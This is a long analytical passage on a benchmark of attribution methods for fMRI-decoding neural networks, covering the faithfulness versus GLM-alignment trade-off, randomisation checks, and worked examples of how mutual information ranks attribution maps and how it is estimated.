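Thomas and colleagues also ran two randomisation checks. They replaced the trained network with one with random weights, and separately with one trained on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised most of them. If an attribution method depends on what the network has learned, its maps should change a lot in both cases. The maps of Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLift SHAP changed the most.

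Their overview of the results uses ticks and crosses, which come out as follows in words:

| Method | Matches the references? | Faithful? | Sensitive to the training labels? | Sensitive to the network's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepLift SHAP | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | No | Yes | No | No |
| LRP | No | Yes | No | No |
| Input×Gradient | No | Yes | No | No |
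| Gradient | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | No | No | No |
| Guided Backpropagation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" means that a method did comparably well, not that it passed a fixed standard. In the statistical analysis behind these verdicts, Thomas and colleagues compared every other method with DeepLift and counted a difference as meaningful if its 94% credible interval excluded zero. A method can therefore get a "no" for matching the references even if its map bears some resemblance to them, as DeepLift did despite finding the fusiform face area.

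### Does redundancy explain the result?

Thomas and colleagues think the trade-off arises because neighbouring voxels carry similar information. A mental state usually involves large clusters of voxels, and a network may need only some of them. A faithful map would then show the subset that the network used, while the GLM would show the whole cluster. They suggest that sensitivity analyses pick out a broader set of voxels because these methods measure how the output would respond to a change in each voxel rather than what each voxel contributed to the decision.

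Independent evidence suggests that brain data are redundant in this way. *Limits of decoding mental states with fMRI* reports that a random 10% of a decoder's voxels was enough to recover its full performance in various tasks. A network could therefore plausibly ignore many voxels that a GLM marks.

But redundancy alone does not explain why the gradient would do better. In the earlier example of two identical voxels, the gradient missed the one that the decoder did not use, just as a contribution score would. A gradient can only show voxels to which the network responds, so the result makes sense only if the network responded to the extra voxels even though they contributed little to its decisions. This can happen when a voxel's activity is close to the baseline, because Input×Gradient then gives it a score near zero however large the gradient is.

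Thomas and colleagues also report that the attributions varied little across the ten networks. This is evidence against the version of the redundancy explanation in which each network relies on an arbitrary subset of interchangeable voxels, because we would then expect the subset to differ between networks with different random starts. Training may still have reliably favoured the voxels with the clearest signal, which would leave out much of each cluster.

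The group analysis suggests another possible explanation, which Thomas and colleagues do not discuss. In a linear decoder, the gradient for a given state is the same in every trial, whereas Input×Gradient varies with each trial's activity. Dividing by variability, as a Z-score does, would favour the gradient and make the Input×Gradient map weaker and patchier, especially with only about nine people. This is a conjecture, because the networks in the benchmark are not linear. The comparison with individual people's maps makes it less likely to be the full explanation, but those maps also combine noisy trials.

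### The recommendations and how they changed

Researchers often need advice on choosing a method. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, selected about 409 neuroimaging studies that used explanation methods and observe that such studies often choose a method without considering its caveats. Thomas and colleagues give two recommendations:

- For understanding how the network makes its decisions, they recommend baseline-based attribution. Their first choice is DeepLift SHAP, because it was faithful and also did well in the randomisation checks. They suggest DeepLift if DeepLift SHAP takes too much computation, and Integrated Gradients if DeepLift is hard to implement for the network in question.
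- For understanding how brain activity relates to mental states, with the network only as a tool, they recommend sensitivity analyses. They prefer Guided Backpropagation for convolutional networks that mainly use ReLUs, and the plain gradient for other networks.

The paper's introduction reports that DeepLift SHAP, DeepLift and Integrated Gradients all performed well in the randomisation checks, but its overview reports this only for DeepLift SHAP. The introduction's claim fits the earlier preprint better, and comparing the two versions shows which findings were stable.

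Thomas and colleagues already reported their main finding in the abstract of the first version, from May 2022, where they wrote that the more faithful methods agreed less well with standard analyses of the fMRI data. By July 2022 they were calling agreement with the GLM map "biological plausibility". In the 2023 article they dropped that phrase and wrote about alignment with other empirical evidence. The new wording is better, because a map can differ from a GLM map and still be biologically right, for example if it shows two regions that are informative only together.

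In the July preprint, Thomas and colleagues used only the GLM reference. They later added the meta-analysis and the Pearson check, changed how they estimated single-trial activity for the Connectome data, searched a different set of network configurations and trained new networks. The mean test accuracies in the preprint were 95.6% for the motor task, 84.5% for working memory and 89.0% for pain and rejection. The working-memory networks in the final article were noticeably less accurate than those in the preprint.

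The two groups of methods still differed in both alignment and faithfulness after these changes, but the randomisation results were less stable. In the preprint, DeepLift and Integrated Gradients also did consistently well in both randomisation checks, and SmoothGrad did well in the one with shuffled labels. The final article gives all three a "no" for both checks. The people and tasks were the same, so the randomisation results seem to depend on details of the networks or the analysis and deserve less weight.

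In the preprint, Thomas and colleagues recommended both baseline-based attribution and backward decomposition, such as LRP, for understanding the network. In the final article, they still count LRP as faithful but recommend only baseline-based methods for this purpose. The overview does not explain the change, because LRP has exactly the same results there as DeepLift and Integrated Gradients, which they do recommend. They also dropped their recommendation of SmoothGrad for networks without ReLUs.

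A more basic problem with the second recommendation, that researchers who want to learn about the brain use the methods that agree best with a GLM, is that they could simply run a GLM. A deep network is most useful if it finds something that a voxel-by-voxel analysis would miss, and agreement with the GLM cannot show which attribution method best reveals it. Thomas and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They advise researchers always to compare attribution maps with standard analyses and related findings, and they think simpler decoders would suffice for many studies with a few mental states and tens to a hundred people.

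### Does the trade-off survive closer inspection?

The objections below are not in the article, except where they mention Thomas and colleagues.

One concern is that the GLM maps and the training data share an origin, so a quirk in the data could affect both. In the pain and rejection data, for example, people looked at a photograph during the rejection trials and a cross during the heat trials. A network could therefore tell the two apart partly from visual activity, without learning anything about pain or rejection. The GLM contrast would contain the same visual difference, so an attribution map that highlighted the visual areas would match it.

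This probably raises the similarity scores overall, but it does not obviously favour sensitivity analyses over the other methods. The meta-analysis gave the same division between methods, which is reassuring. But both references favour effects that voxel-by-voxel tests can detect, so if sensitivity analyses produce maps more like the results of such tests, they would score higher against both. With that qualification, the alignment result holds up well.

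The faithfulness test is more of a problem because it sets voxels to zero. In a linear model, f = Σ wᵢxᵢ, setting voxel i to zero lowers the output by exactly wᵢxᵢ, which is both its Input×Gradient score and its Integrated Gradients score with a baseline of zeros. So for any number of voxels, zeroing those with the highest scores lowers the output as much as possible.

Suppose a network distinguishes faces from tools by computing f = x₁ + 2x₂ − 5x₃, where a positive output means "faces". In a faces trial with x = (4, 1, 1), the output is 1, so the network is right. The Input×Gradient scores are (4, 2, −5) and the absolute gradients are (1, 2, 5). The table shows what happens as the highest-ranked voxels are set to zero.

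| Ranking | Order of removal | Output after one | Output after two | Output after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, with sign | 1, 2, 3 | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| Input×Gradient, absolute value | 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient, absolute value | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Removing voxels in the order of the signed ranking makes the network wrong after a single voxel. The absolute gradient ranks the third voxel first. That voxel is the network's strongest evidence against faces, so removing it makes the network more confident in the right answer. Input×Gradient also ranks that voxel first when its sign is dropped. The middle row comes from the same method as the top row and explains the network no less accurately, but it scores worse because rankings score higher on this test when they remove evidence for the correct answer and leave the evidence against it.

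The formulas of all five methods that passed the test multiply by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, while those of the four sensitivity analyses, which failed, do not. This matters when a voxel has below-zero activity and a positive gradient. The voxel is then lowering the score, and setting it to zero would raise the score, but a gradient map would still give it a positive value even if the method kept the sign. Gradient and SmoothGrad also used absolute values in the benchmark, whereas the five successful methods keep the sign. That difference can't fully explain the failures, because Thomas and colleagues' formulas for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do not take absolute values, and those methods failed as well.

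A different test could reverse the ranking of the methods. Suppose the experimenter changed each selected voxel by the same small amount, in whichever direction lowered the output. In the linear model, the absolute gradient would then give the best possible ranking of voxels, and Input×Gradient would look unfaithful. As in the investment example, how much a voxel contributed to the output differs from how much changing it would alter the output, and the occlusion test measures only the contribution.

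A voxel set to zero still carries information. The Connectome trial maps measure activity relative to the rest periods, so a zeroed voxel looks roughly as it does when the person is resting. If the fusiform face area looks inactive in a faces trial, the network may become more likely to classify the trial as tools. Thomas and colleagues note that occlusion can make a network consistently misclassify one state as another, and that accuracy sometimes fell below chance. If occlusion only removed information, accuracy would stay near chance.

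The redundancy of brain data is another reason for doubt. If a random tenth of the voxels is often enough for decoding, the half that remains at the highest occlusion rate may still contain plenty of information, and the network may fail because it has never seen a brain map with large areas set to zero. However, occlusion removes the highest-ranked voxels, so those that remain may be less informative than a random sample. Training a new network on the remaining voxels would show how much information they contain.

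There is some evidence that the faithful methods did not do best only because their baseline matched the test. DeepLift SHAP passed even though it uses real trials as baselines, not zeros, and half of the Integrated Gradients score came from the dataset average. The networks are also non-linear, so no method was guaranteed to do best. Still, it is safer to say only that these methods better predicted what happens when voxels are set to zero. It remains open whether they describe the networks more faithfully in general, and whether the trade-off holds more broadly. The data and code are public, so someone could repeat the test using absolute values for every method, or replacing voxels with values from other trials.

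### Do other studies find the same division?

Results on time series only partly match those of the fMRI benchmark. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* tests attribution methods on neural networks that classify time series, ranks the methods by faithfulness across several datasets and networks, and sorts them into four groups. Integrated Gradients ranks above the plain gradient, as in the fMRI benchmark. But DeepLift and Input×Gradient are in the same middle group as the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The wide gap that Thomas and colleagues found between families is therefore not a general property of these methods, although time series and brain maps differ in too many ways to say why the results differ.

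Evidence from structural brain scans is hard to apply to the question. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a 2024 review, found 18 studies that compared explanations with a reference numerically. Several of these studied people who developed Alzheimer's disease, and made the reference by subtracting a person's later scan from an earlier one. Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both agreed with these difference maps much less well than explanations from generative models, which are trained to produce images. The two methods come from opposite sides of the supposed trade-off, which suggests that the choice between them may matter less than the kind of model.

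The most direct conflict with the fMRI results comes from a study of electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) simulated recordings with signals at known times, frequencies and places, and tested twelve methods on convolutional networks. DeepLift located signals in time most accurately, followed by LRP and Input×Gradient. Guided Backpropagation, which best matched the references in the fMRI study, was among the worst at finding the correct scalp channels.

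Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal's randomisation checks also gave the opposite result to those of Thomas and colleagues. When they randomised the weights or the labels, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps stayed similar, while the DeepLift, LRP and Input×Gradient maps changed. They measured similarity with correlation and a structural similarity index, whereas Thomas and colleagues used mutual information for these checks. The measure may account for some of the disagreement, but the data and networks were different too. The Pearson check in the fMRI study doesn't help explain the disagreement, because Thomas and colleagues report it only for the comparison with GLM maps.

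## What does mutual information measure when applied to two maps?

Mutual information measures how much knowing one map reduces uncertainty about the other. To compute it, a researcher puts both maps on the same grid and records two numbers for each voxel, the attribution score x and the reference value y. Thomas and colleagues treat each map this way, as a list of all its voxel values. A 1.6-litre brain contains 200,000 voxels measuring 2 mm on each side, so the comparison uses about 200,000 pairs.

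The order of the pairs makes no difference, so the calculation doesn't use the voxels' positions. If each map marks one small patch and the patches don't overlap, mutual information is the same whether the patches are one voxel apart or on opposite sides of the brain.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only 100 voxels, and each map simply divides them into high and low.

| | Reference high | Reference low | Total |
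|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution high | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Attribution low | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Entropy measures how uncertain a value is before anyone has seen it. If p(y) is the share of voxels with value y, the entropy of the reference map is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

Half of the voxels are high in the reference, so H(Y) = −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = 0.693 nats. The unit is nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms would give 1 bit.

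Now suppose someone learns that a voxel is high in the attribution map. The chance that it is also high in the reference rises from 50% to 80%, and the entropy of an 80:20 split is 0.500 nats. Learning that a voxel is low in the attribution map reduces the entropy by the same amount. Knowing the attribution score therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats, which is the mutual information of the two maps.

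The general formula is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) ln [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the maps were unrelated. In the example, each cell would hold 25 voxels if the maps were unrelated. Each cell with 40 voxels contributes 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.1880, and each cell with 10 contributes 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.25) = −0.0916. The four contributions add up to 0.193 again. For continuous values, the sum becomes an integral and the shares become probability densities.

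### Properties that matter for comparing maps

Mutual information is zero only if the maps are independent, meaning that knowing a voxel's value in one map doesn't help in guessing its value in the other. A correlation can be zero even when the maps are closely related. Suppose a GLM map takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the attribution map gives their absolute values, 1, 0 and 1. The correlation is zero, but the mutual information is 0.637 nats, because the GLM value determines the attribution score.

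Such relations also occur in real data. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) compared the activity of a cancer gene with that of 12,599 other genes under 336 conditions. Foster and Grassberger picked out two genes whose rank correlation with the cancer gene was below 0.1 in absolute value, but whose estimated mutual information with it was above 0.3 nats. The plots suggested that the data mixed two very different populations of cells.

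Thomas and colleagues chose mutual information partly because they expected relations of this kind. A network can recognise a mental state by voxels that are less active than usual, and an attribution map may give those voxels high scores while the GLM gives them negative values. In the maps for faces, DeepLift SHAP, Gradient and SmoothGrad did this in part of the occipital cortex. They also chose mutual information because it is symmetric. Swapping the two maps doesn't change it, so it takes account of voxels that only one of them highlights. Pearson correlation is symmetric too, so only the first reason favours mutual information over it.

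Relabelling the values of either map does not change the mutual information, provided that different values stay different. For example, a researcher can multiply every score by 1,000 or take logarithms of positive scores. For continuous values, the change has to be smooth and reversible. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004) prove this in *Estimating Mutual Information* by showing that such a change rescales the joint density and the product of the separate densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Taking absolute values is not reversible, so it can lower the mutual information.

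Reversing the sign of every score is also a relabelling, so mutual information does not distinguish positive from negative association. If the attribution map in the example were high in 10 of the 50 voxels that are high in the reference and in 40 of the 50 that are low, the mutual information would still be 0.193 nats. *A Mutual Information Approach to Calculating Nonlinearity* (2015) shows four scatter plots, one rising, one falling, one wavy and one bell-shaped, that all have a mutual information of 1.32 nats. A high value therefore does not establish that the attribution map highlights the right voxels.

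A mutual information score is also hard to interpret by itself. For maps with a limited set of values, it cannot exceed the entropy of either map. An attribution map that perfectly reproduces the reference gets the maximum score, which is 0.693 nats if the reference marks half of the voxels but only 0.199 if it marks 5%. Scores for different attribution methods are therefore directly comparable only when they use the same reference. For continuous maps, mutual information has no upper limit.

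### Converting mutual information into a correlation

If x and y jointly follow a Gaussian distribution with correlation r, the mutual information is

I = −½ ln(1 − r²)

| Correlation r | Mutual information in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 0.144 |
| 0.8 | 0.511 |

For weak correlations this is roughly r²/2, so doubling r makes the mutual information about four times as large. Averaging mutual information can therefore rank methods differently from averaging correlations. Suppose method A correlates with the reference at 0.5 for each of two mental states, and method B at 0.1 for one and 0.7 for the other. Method A has the higher average correlation, 0.5 against 0.4, but method B has the higher average mutual information, 0.171 against 0.144. Thomas and colleagues average mutual information over the states in each dataset, so one state that a method matched very well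 could raise its average considerably. They found the same pattern with Pearson correlations, so this is unlikely to explain their main result.

The conversion can be badly wrong if the maps are not Gaussian. Kraskov and colleagues stated in an appendix that the formula gives the minimum mutual information for any distribution with correlation r. Foster and Grassberger showed that this is false in general but holds if x and y each have a Gaussian distribution. They constructed a case in which the correlation is close to 1 and the mutual information is close to 0, though they thought such cases unlikely in practice except with outliers.

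Thresholded brain maps can come close to such a case. If two maps mark the same 1% of voxels and are zero everywhere else, their correlation is exactly 1, but their mutual information is only 0.056 nats because there was little uncertainty to remove. The Gaussian formula would convert that figure to a correlation of 0.33.

### Estimating it by counting in bins

The formulas require probabilities, but a researcher has only a finite list of voxels. The most direct solution is to turn continuous maps into a table like the one above:

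1. Divide the range of each map into bins.
2. Count how many voxels fall into each combination of bins.
3. Divide the counts by the number of voxels and put the resulting shares into the formula.

The estimate of mutual information depends on the number of bins. Very few bins merge different values and hide part of the relation between the maps, while very many leave the cells of the joint histogram so sparsely filled that chance differences between them look like a relation. By the usual approximation, the estimate for two unrelated maps, each divided into B bins, is about (B − 1)²/(2N), where N is the number of voxels. With 200,000 independent voxels, that is 0.0002 nats for 10 bins and 0.025 nats for 100 bins, which is equivalent to a Gaussian correlation of 0.22. If the bins are so narrow that each voxel has its own row and column in the histogram, the estimate is ln N, or 12.2 nats,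 whatever the maps look like.

Bins that adapt to the data estimate mutual information better than fixed bins. But when Kraskov and colleagues tested an established adaptive-binning method on correlated Gaussian data, they found that its systematic errors were about ten times those of their own method, except in very large samples.

### Estimating it from nearest neighbours

Kraskov and colleagues' method avoids fixed bins by looking at the surroundings of each data point. Imagine a scatter plot with one point per voxel, its attribution score on the horizontal axis and its reference value on the vertical axis. The calculation has four steps:

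1. For point i, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their horizontal and vertical differences. This draws a square around the point.
2. Count the other points whose horizontal difference from i is smaller than that distance, however far away they are vertically. Call this number nₓ.
3. Do the same for the vertical difference to get n_y.
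4. Average over all points in the formula

I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the average, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and corrects it for small ones.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 voxels, k = 3, and the vertical strip around one point contains 200 other points and the horizontal strip 150. If the maps were unrelated, the square where the strips cross should contain about 200 × 150/10,000 = 3 points. It does contain 3, so this point is no evidence of a relation. If the strips contained only 60 and 50 points, chance would put 0.3 points in the square. The square still contains 3, ten times as many, so this point contributes roughly ln 10 = 2.3 nats to the average.

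Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*, explain that increasing k makes the estimate less noisy but can miss fine structure. Kraskov and colleagues suggest k = 2 to 4 for most purposes, and much larger values for testing whether two variables are independent. Thomas and colleagues computed their estimates with the Python library scikit-learn, using its default of k = 3.

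Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimate averaged zero for every pair of independent variables they tested, though they could not prove that it always would. This is useful for brain maps, where the question is often whether two maps agree at all. But the derivation assumes that the points are drawn independently, which is not true of neighbouring voxels.

Holmes and Nemenman point out that no estimator is unbiased for all continuous data. They recommend repeating the calculation on smaller parts of the data and with different values of k. If the estimate changes with the amount of data by more than its random error, it is probably biased. The fMRI benchmark does not include this check, but its Pearson correlations do not depend on k.

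### What the software does to the maps first

The distances in the first step depend on the units of the two maps, so one map could dominate if its numbers were much larger. scikit-learn's *_mutual_info.py* (version 1.7.2, newer than the fMRI study) therefore divides each map by its standard deviation, without subtracting the mean. It then adds random noise about ten billion times smaller than the typical values to separate voxels with identical values, as Kraskov and colleagues advise. The mutual information estimate is in nats.

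Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of units but not of a distribution's shape. Taking logarithms does not change the mutual information, but it may change the estimate. Kraskov and colleagues' method failed on one very skewed distribution but gave excellent results after they took logarithms of both variables. An attribution map with a few huge scores and many tiny ones could cause the same problem, so it is worth recomputing the estimate after replacing the values in each map with their ranks.

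### Where the estimates go wrong

Mutual information is harder to estimate for very strong relations than for weak ones. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) proves that the number of points needed for an accurate nearest-neighbour estimate grows exponentially with the true mutual information. The method treats points as evenly spread within each square, but if y is almost a function of x, the points lie along a thin line and leave most of the square empty, which makes the estimate too low.

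The formula also has a ceiling. If someone compares a continuous map with itself, the true mutual information is infinite, but the formula gives only ψ(N) − ψ(k), because each strip contains just the k − 1 points inside the square. For k = 3, that is 11.3 nats with 200,000 voxels and 6.0 with 1,000 brain regions. The ceiling matters little when an attribution map only loosely resembles its reference, but more when researchers compare two nearly identical attribution maps, such as those from Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient.

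Exact zeros cause a different problem. Some attribution methods give many voxels a score of exactly zero, and thresholding a map has the same effect. The nearest-neighbour formula assumes that no two values are the same. When many are, the nearest neighbours may be at distance zero, and the counts become unreliable. Holmes and Nemenman drew samples of 200 points with a true mutual information of 0.32 bits, and the estimates averaged 0.32 bits. When they resampled one dataset with replacement, as researchers often do to get error bars, the duplicated points raised the average estimate to 1.32 bits.

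Researchers disagree about how well adding noise solves this problem. Kraskov and colleagues report that it gave satisfactory results in all their cases. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017) found in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* that an estimator designed for data that mix repeated and continuous values did better on such data than adding noise. If a point's k-th nearest neighbour is at distance zero, their estimator replaces k with the number of points at the same location. Otherwise it keeps k.

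Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, noticed that several points can also tie at a distance above zero. Keeping k then undercounts the points in the square and makes the estimate too low, so they count all of them.

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Density estimation with atoms, and functional estimation for mixed discrete-continuous data*, estimate quantities such as mutual information using only observations that occur once. For brain maps, this would answer a narrower question because it would ignore voxels where both maps are zero, and the researcher may want to count those as agreement.

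Leaving out the empty space around the head is especially important. Suppose three-quarters of the voxels lie outside the brain and are zero in both maps, while inside the brain the maps are nonzero and unrelated. Their mutual information over the whole image is 0.562 nats, the same as for a Gaussian correlation of 0.82. A zero in one map does predict a zero in the other, so this value is not an estimation error, but the prediction works only because both maps show a brain of the same shape.

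Estimates can also be slightly negative, although true mutual information never is. Scikit-learn replaces negative estimates with zero, which is sensible for a single comparison but distorts averages. If four comparisons of unrelated maps give −0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, their average is correctly zero, but replacing the negative values raises it to 0.0075. This small bias makes unrelated maps look slightly related, so researchers who average many weak comparisons should keep the negative values.

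### Why mutual information is common in image registration

Mutual information was also widely used in medical imaging for registration, which means moving or deforming one scan until its anatomy lines up with that of another. If the scans are of different types, their intensities need not rise and fall together. For example, bone is bright in a CT scan and dark in many MRI scans, while other tissues are bright in one and intermediate in the other. Each tissue still looks fairly consistent within each scan, so when the scans are aligned, the intensity in one predicts the intensity in the other. When they are misaligned, bone in one scan overlaps a mixture of tissues in the other, and the prediction gets worse. A program can therefore try different positions and keep the one with the highest mutual information, without knowing in advance which intensities correspond.

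Even in registration, the choice of measure can change which result looks best. Nazib, Galloway and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of Image Registration Tools on High-Resolution 3D Brain Images*, tested five programs on images of mouse brains. When they registered different brains to one another, ANTS had the highest average correlation (0.93 for one brain and 0.95 for the other), slightly above Elastix (0.92 and 0.94). But Elastix had much higher mutual information (2.41 and 2.29) than ANTS (1.43 and 1.52).

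Part of the explanation may be the measure each program was set to maximise, since Nazib and colleagues had set ANTS to maximise correlation. In a separate test, they set Elastix to maximise correlation, and it scored 0.93 on correlation and 0.89 on mutual information. When they set it to maximise mutual information instead, it scored 0.88 on correlation and 1.02 on mutual information.

A similarity measure has to do different things in registration and in judging an explanation. In registration, the relation between the two images' intensities doesn't matter, so bone can be white in one and black in the other as long as it ends up on top of bone. In an attribution map, a high score means that a voxel mattered, so researchers want to know whether high scores fall on high or low reference values. Researchers can also check a registration by eye. Nazib and colleagues overlaid the brains and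 saw that Elastix had misplaced parts of the hippocampus more than ANTS had, which helped them decide in favour of ANTS. Attribution maps are hard to judge by eye, so researchers usually don't have this check.

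## When does mutual information favour the wrong map?

Researchers can't reliably check attribution maps by eye, so those who rank them by mutual information have to trust the scores. A small example shows that mutual information can rank maps in exactly the opposite order from correlation. Which ranking is right depends on whether a decrease in a voxel's activity should count differently from an increase.

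### Three maps and one reference

Suppose a simplified GLM map for faces has 100 voxels. Its value is +1 in the 20 voxels that were more active when people saw faces, −1 in the 20 that were less active, and 0 in the other 60. A researcher compares it with three attribution maps:

- Map A gives a score of 1 to 16 of the 20 more active voxels and 0 to everything else.
- Map B is the reference with all its signs reversed.
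- Map C is the absolute value of the reference, so it gives 1 to all 40 voxels whose activity changed.

For map A, the counts are as follows.

| | Reference +1 | Reference 0 | Reference −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A = 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Map A = 0 | 4 | 60 | 20 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

The contributions of the four filled cells, calculated as in the earlier example, add up to the mutual information:

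0.16 ln(0.16/0.032) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.168) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.504) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.168) = 0.2575 − 0.0574 + 0.1046 + 0.0349 = 0.340 nats

In map B, each score goes with exactly one reference value. Knowing the score removes all uncertainty about the reference, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the reference, −(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.950 nats. Map C has only two values, and the reference value determines which one occurs, so its mutual information with the reference equals its own entropy, −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6) = 0.673 nats.

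Pearson correlation divides the covariance of two maps by the product of their standard deviations. The reference has mean 0 and variance 0.4. Map A has mean 0.16 and variance 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.1344, and its covariance with the reference is 0.16, so the correlation is 0.16/√(0.4 × 0.1344) = 0.69. The correlation is −1 for map B and 0 for map C, because map C's 20 positive products cancel its 20 negative ones.

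The last column of the next table shows the correlations if the researcher first takes absolute values of both maps. The absolute reference has mean 0.4 and variance 0.24. Its covariance with map A is 0.16 − 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.096, so the correlation is 0.096/√(0.24 × 0.1344) = 0.53.

| Map | Mutual information in nats | Correlation | Correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.340 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
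| B | 0.950 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0.673 | 0 | 1 |

Map A is the best of the three if the researcher wants to know which parts of the brain become more active when people see faces. It finds most of those voxels and marks nothing else, whereas map B gives them its lowest scores. But if the researcher wants to know which parts respond differently to faces, in either direction, map A misses 24 of the 40 relevant voxels, while B and C miss none.

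Mutual information gives the wrong order for both questions. It puts map A last when direction matters. When direction doesn't matter, B and C should tie, but B scores higher because it also contains information about direction, in reverse.

A simple mistake could produce map B. The benchmark's pain and rejection dataset has only two states, so the GLM map for rejection is the map for heat with its signs reversed. An attribution map for heat has the same mutual information with both, so a program that compared it with the wrong one would return the same score. A correlation would change sign, so the Pearson check makes this error unlikely in the benchmark. The group attribution maps for heat and rejection are also the same map with opposite signs, so the benchmark's average over the two states counts one GLM comparison twice, although the two meta-analysis maps are separate.

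### Do the reasons for choosing it hold up?

Thomas and colleagues chose mutual information partly because a network may recognise a mental state by areas that are less active than usual. Thomas had found this in an earlier study, *Evaluating deep transfer learning for whole-brain cognitive decoding* (2021), which used LRP to explain two networks. Both networks recognised tongue movements mainly from the ventromedial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortices. The GLM showed that these areas were less active during tongue movements than during movements of the fingers or toes. One of the networks made no use of the lower motor cortex, although the GLM showed raised activity there.

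The same thing happened in other tasks. Both networks used low activity in the superior temporal gyrus as evidence that a person was doing arithmetic rather than answering questions about a fable. One of them recognised faces partly by low activity in an area that responds to places, and places partly by low activity in the fusiform face area.

So the concern is justified, and an ordinary correlation would penalise a correct map of such a network. Suppose a linear decoder has a weight of +1 on each more active voxel and −1 on each less active one. For a typical faces trial, Input×Gradient multiplies each voxel's input by its weight, either +1 by +1 or −1 by −1, so both kinds of voxel score 1. The resulting map, C, describes the decoder correctly but has a correlation of 0 with the GLM map.

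Instead of using mutual information, a researcher who expects this can correlate the attribution map with the absolute value of the reference, which gives map C a correlation of 1. Whether to take the absolute value of the attribution map as well depends on what its negative values mean. In the benchmark's group maps, a negative value marks a voxel that received lower scores for this state than for the others. Such a voxel shouldn't count as important for the state, so it is better to keep the sign. Map B then has a correlation of 0 with the absolute reference, while A and C still have 0.53 and 1.

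Splitting the reference in two can be more informative. One part has a 1 at each of the 20 more active voxels, and the other has a 1 at each of the 20 less active voxels. The researcher then correlates the attribution map with each part.

| Map | Correlation with the more active voxels | Correlation with the less active voxels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| B | −0.79 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.61 |

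These numbers distinguish a map of raised activity from a reversed map and from one that covers both directions. No single score does that.

Thomas and colleagues' other reason was symmetry, which Pearson correlation shares, with or without absolute values. Symmetry also has a drawback here. Suppose the reference marks 40 of 100 voxels and the attribution map marks only 20 of those. The mutual information is 0.223 nats, the same as if the reference marks 20 voxels and the attribution map marks those and 20 others. In the first case the network may have ignored redundant voxels, and in the second it may have used voxels that are informative only in combination with others. Thomas and colleagues mention both possibilities when they explain their choice. The attribution map could be a correct account of the network in either case, but a symmetric measure lowers the score without showing which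 kind of mismatch was responsible.

### Other ways a score can mislead

Reversing the signs is only one way to recode a map without losing mutual information. Suppose map D gives a score of 2 to the 60 voxels where the reference is 0, a score of 1 to the 20 less active voxels, and a score of 0 to the 20 more active ones. Its highest scores are all in voxels that did not respond to faces. But each score corresponds to one reference value, so the mutual information is 0.950 nats, the maximum. The correlation with the absolute reference is −0.92, which shows that the map is nearly the reverse of the correct one.

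This property is useful for comparing groupings, because calling a group 1 or 7 doesn't change which items are in it. For example, scikit-learn's *normalized_mutual_info_score* compares two ways of sorting the same items into groups, and according to its documentation, permuting the labels doesn't change the score. With attribution scores, however, a voxel with a score of 2 should matter more than a voxel with a score of 1, and mutual information ignores that order.

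A map can also have high mutual information just because it has many different values. For example, a map could have 50 different scores, each shared by two voxels chosen at random. It would contain no information about faces. But in 43% of the pairs, on average, both voxels have the same reference value, so the score identifies that value exactly. In the other 57%, two values are equally likely, which leaves ln 2 = 0.693 nats of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.392 nats, so the mutual information is 0.950 − 0.392 = 0.558 nats. This is higher than the mutual information of map A, which has only two values. If every voxel had a different random score, the mutual information would reach the full 0.950 nats.

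A researcher who counts exact values or uses many narrow bins can run into this problem, and rounding the scores differently could change the ranking. The nearest-neighbour estimates in the fMRI benchmark should mostly avoid it, since estimates of this kind averaged zero for unrelated variables in Kraskov and colleagues' tests.

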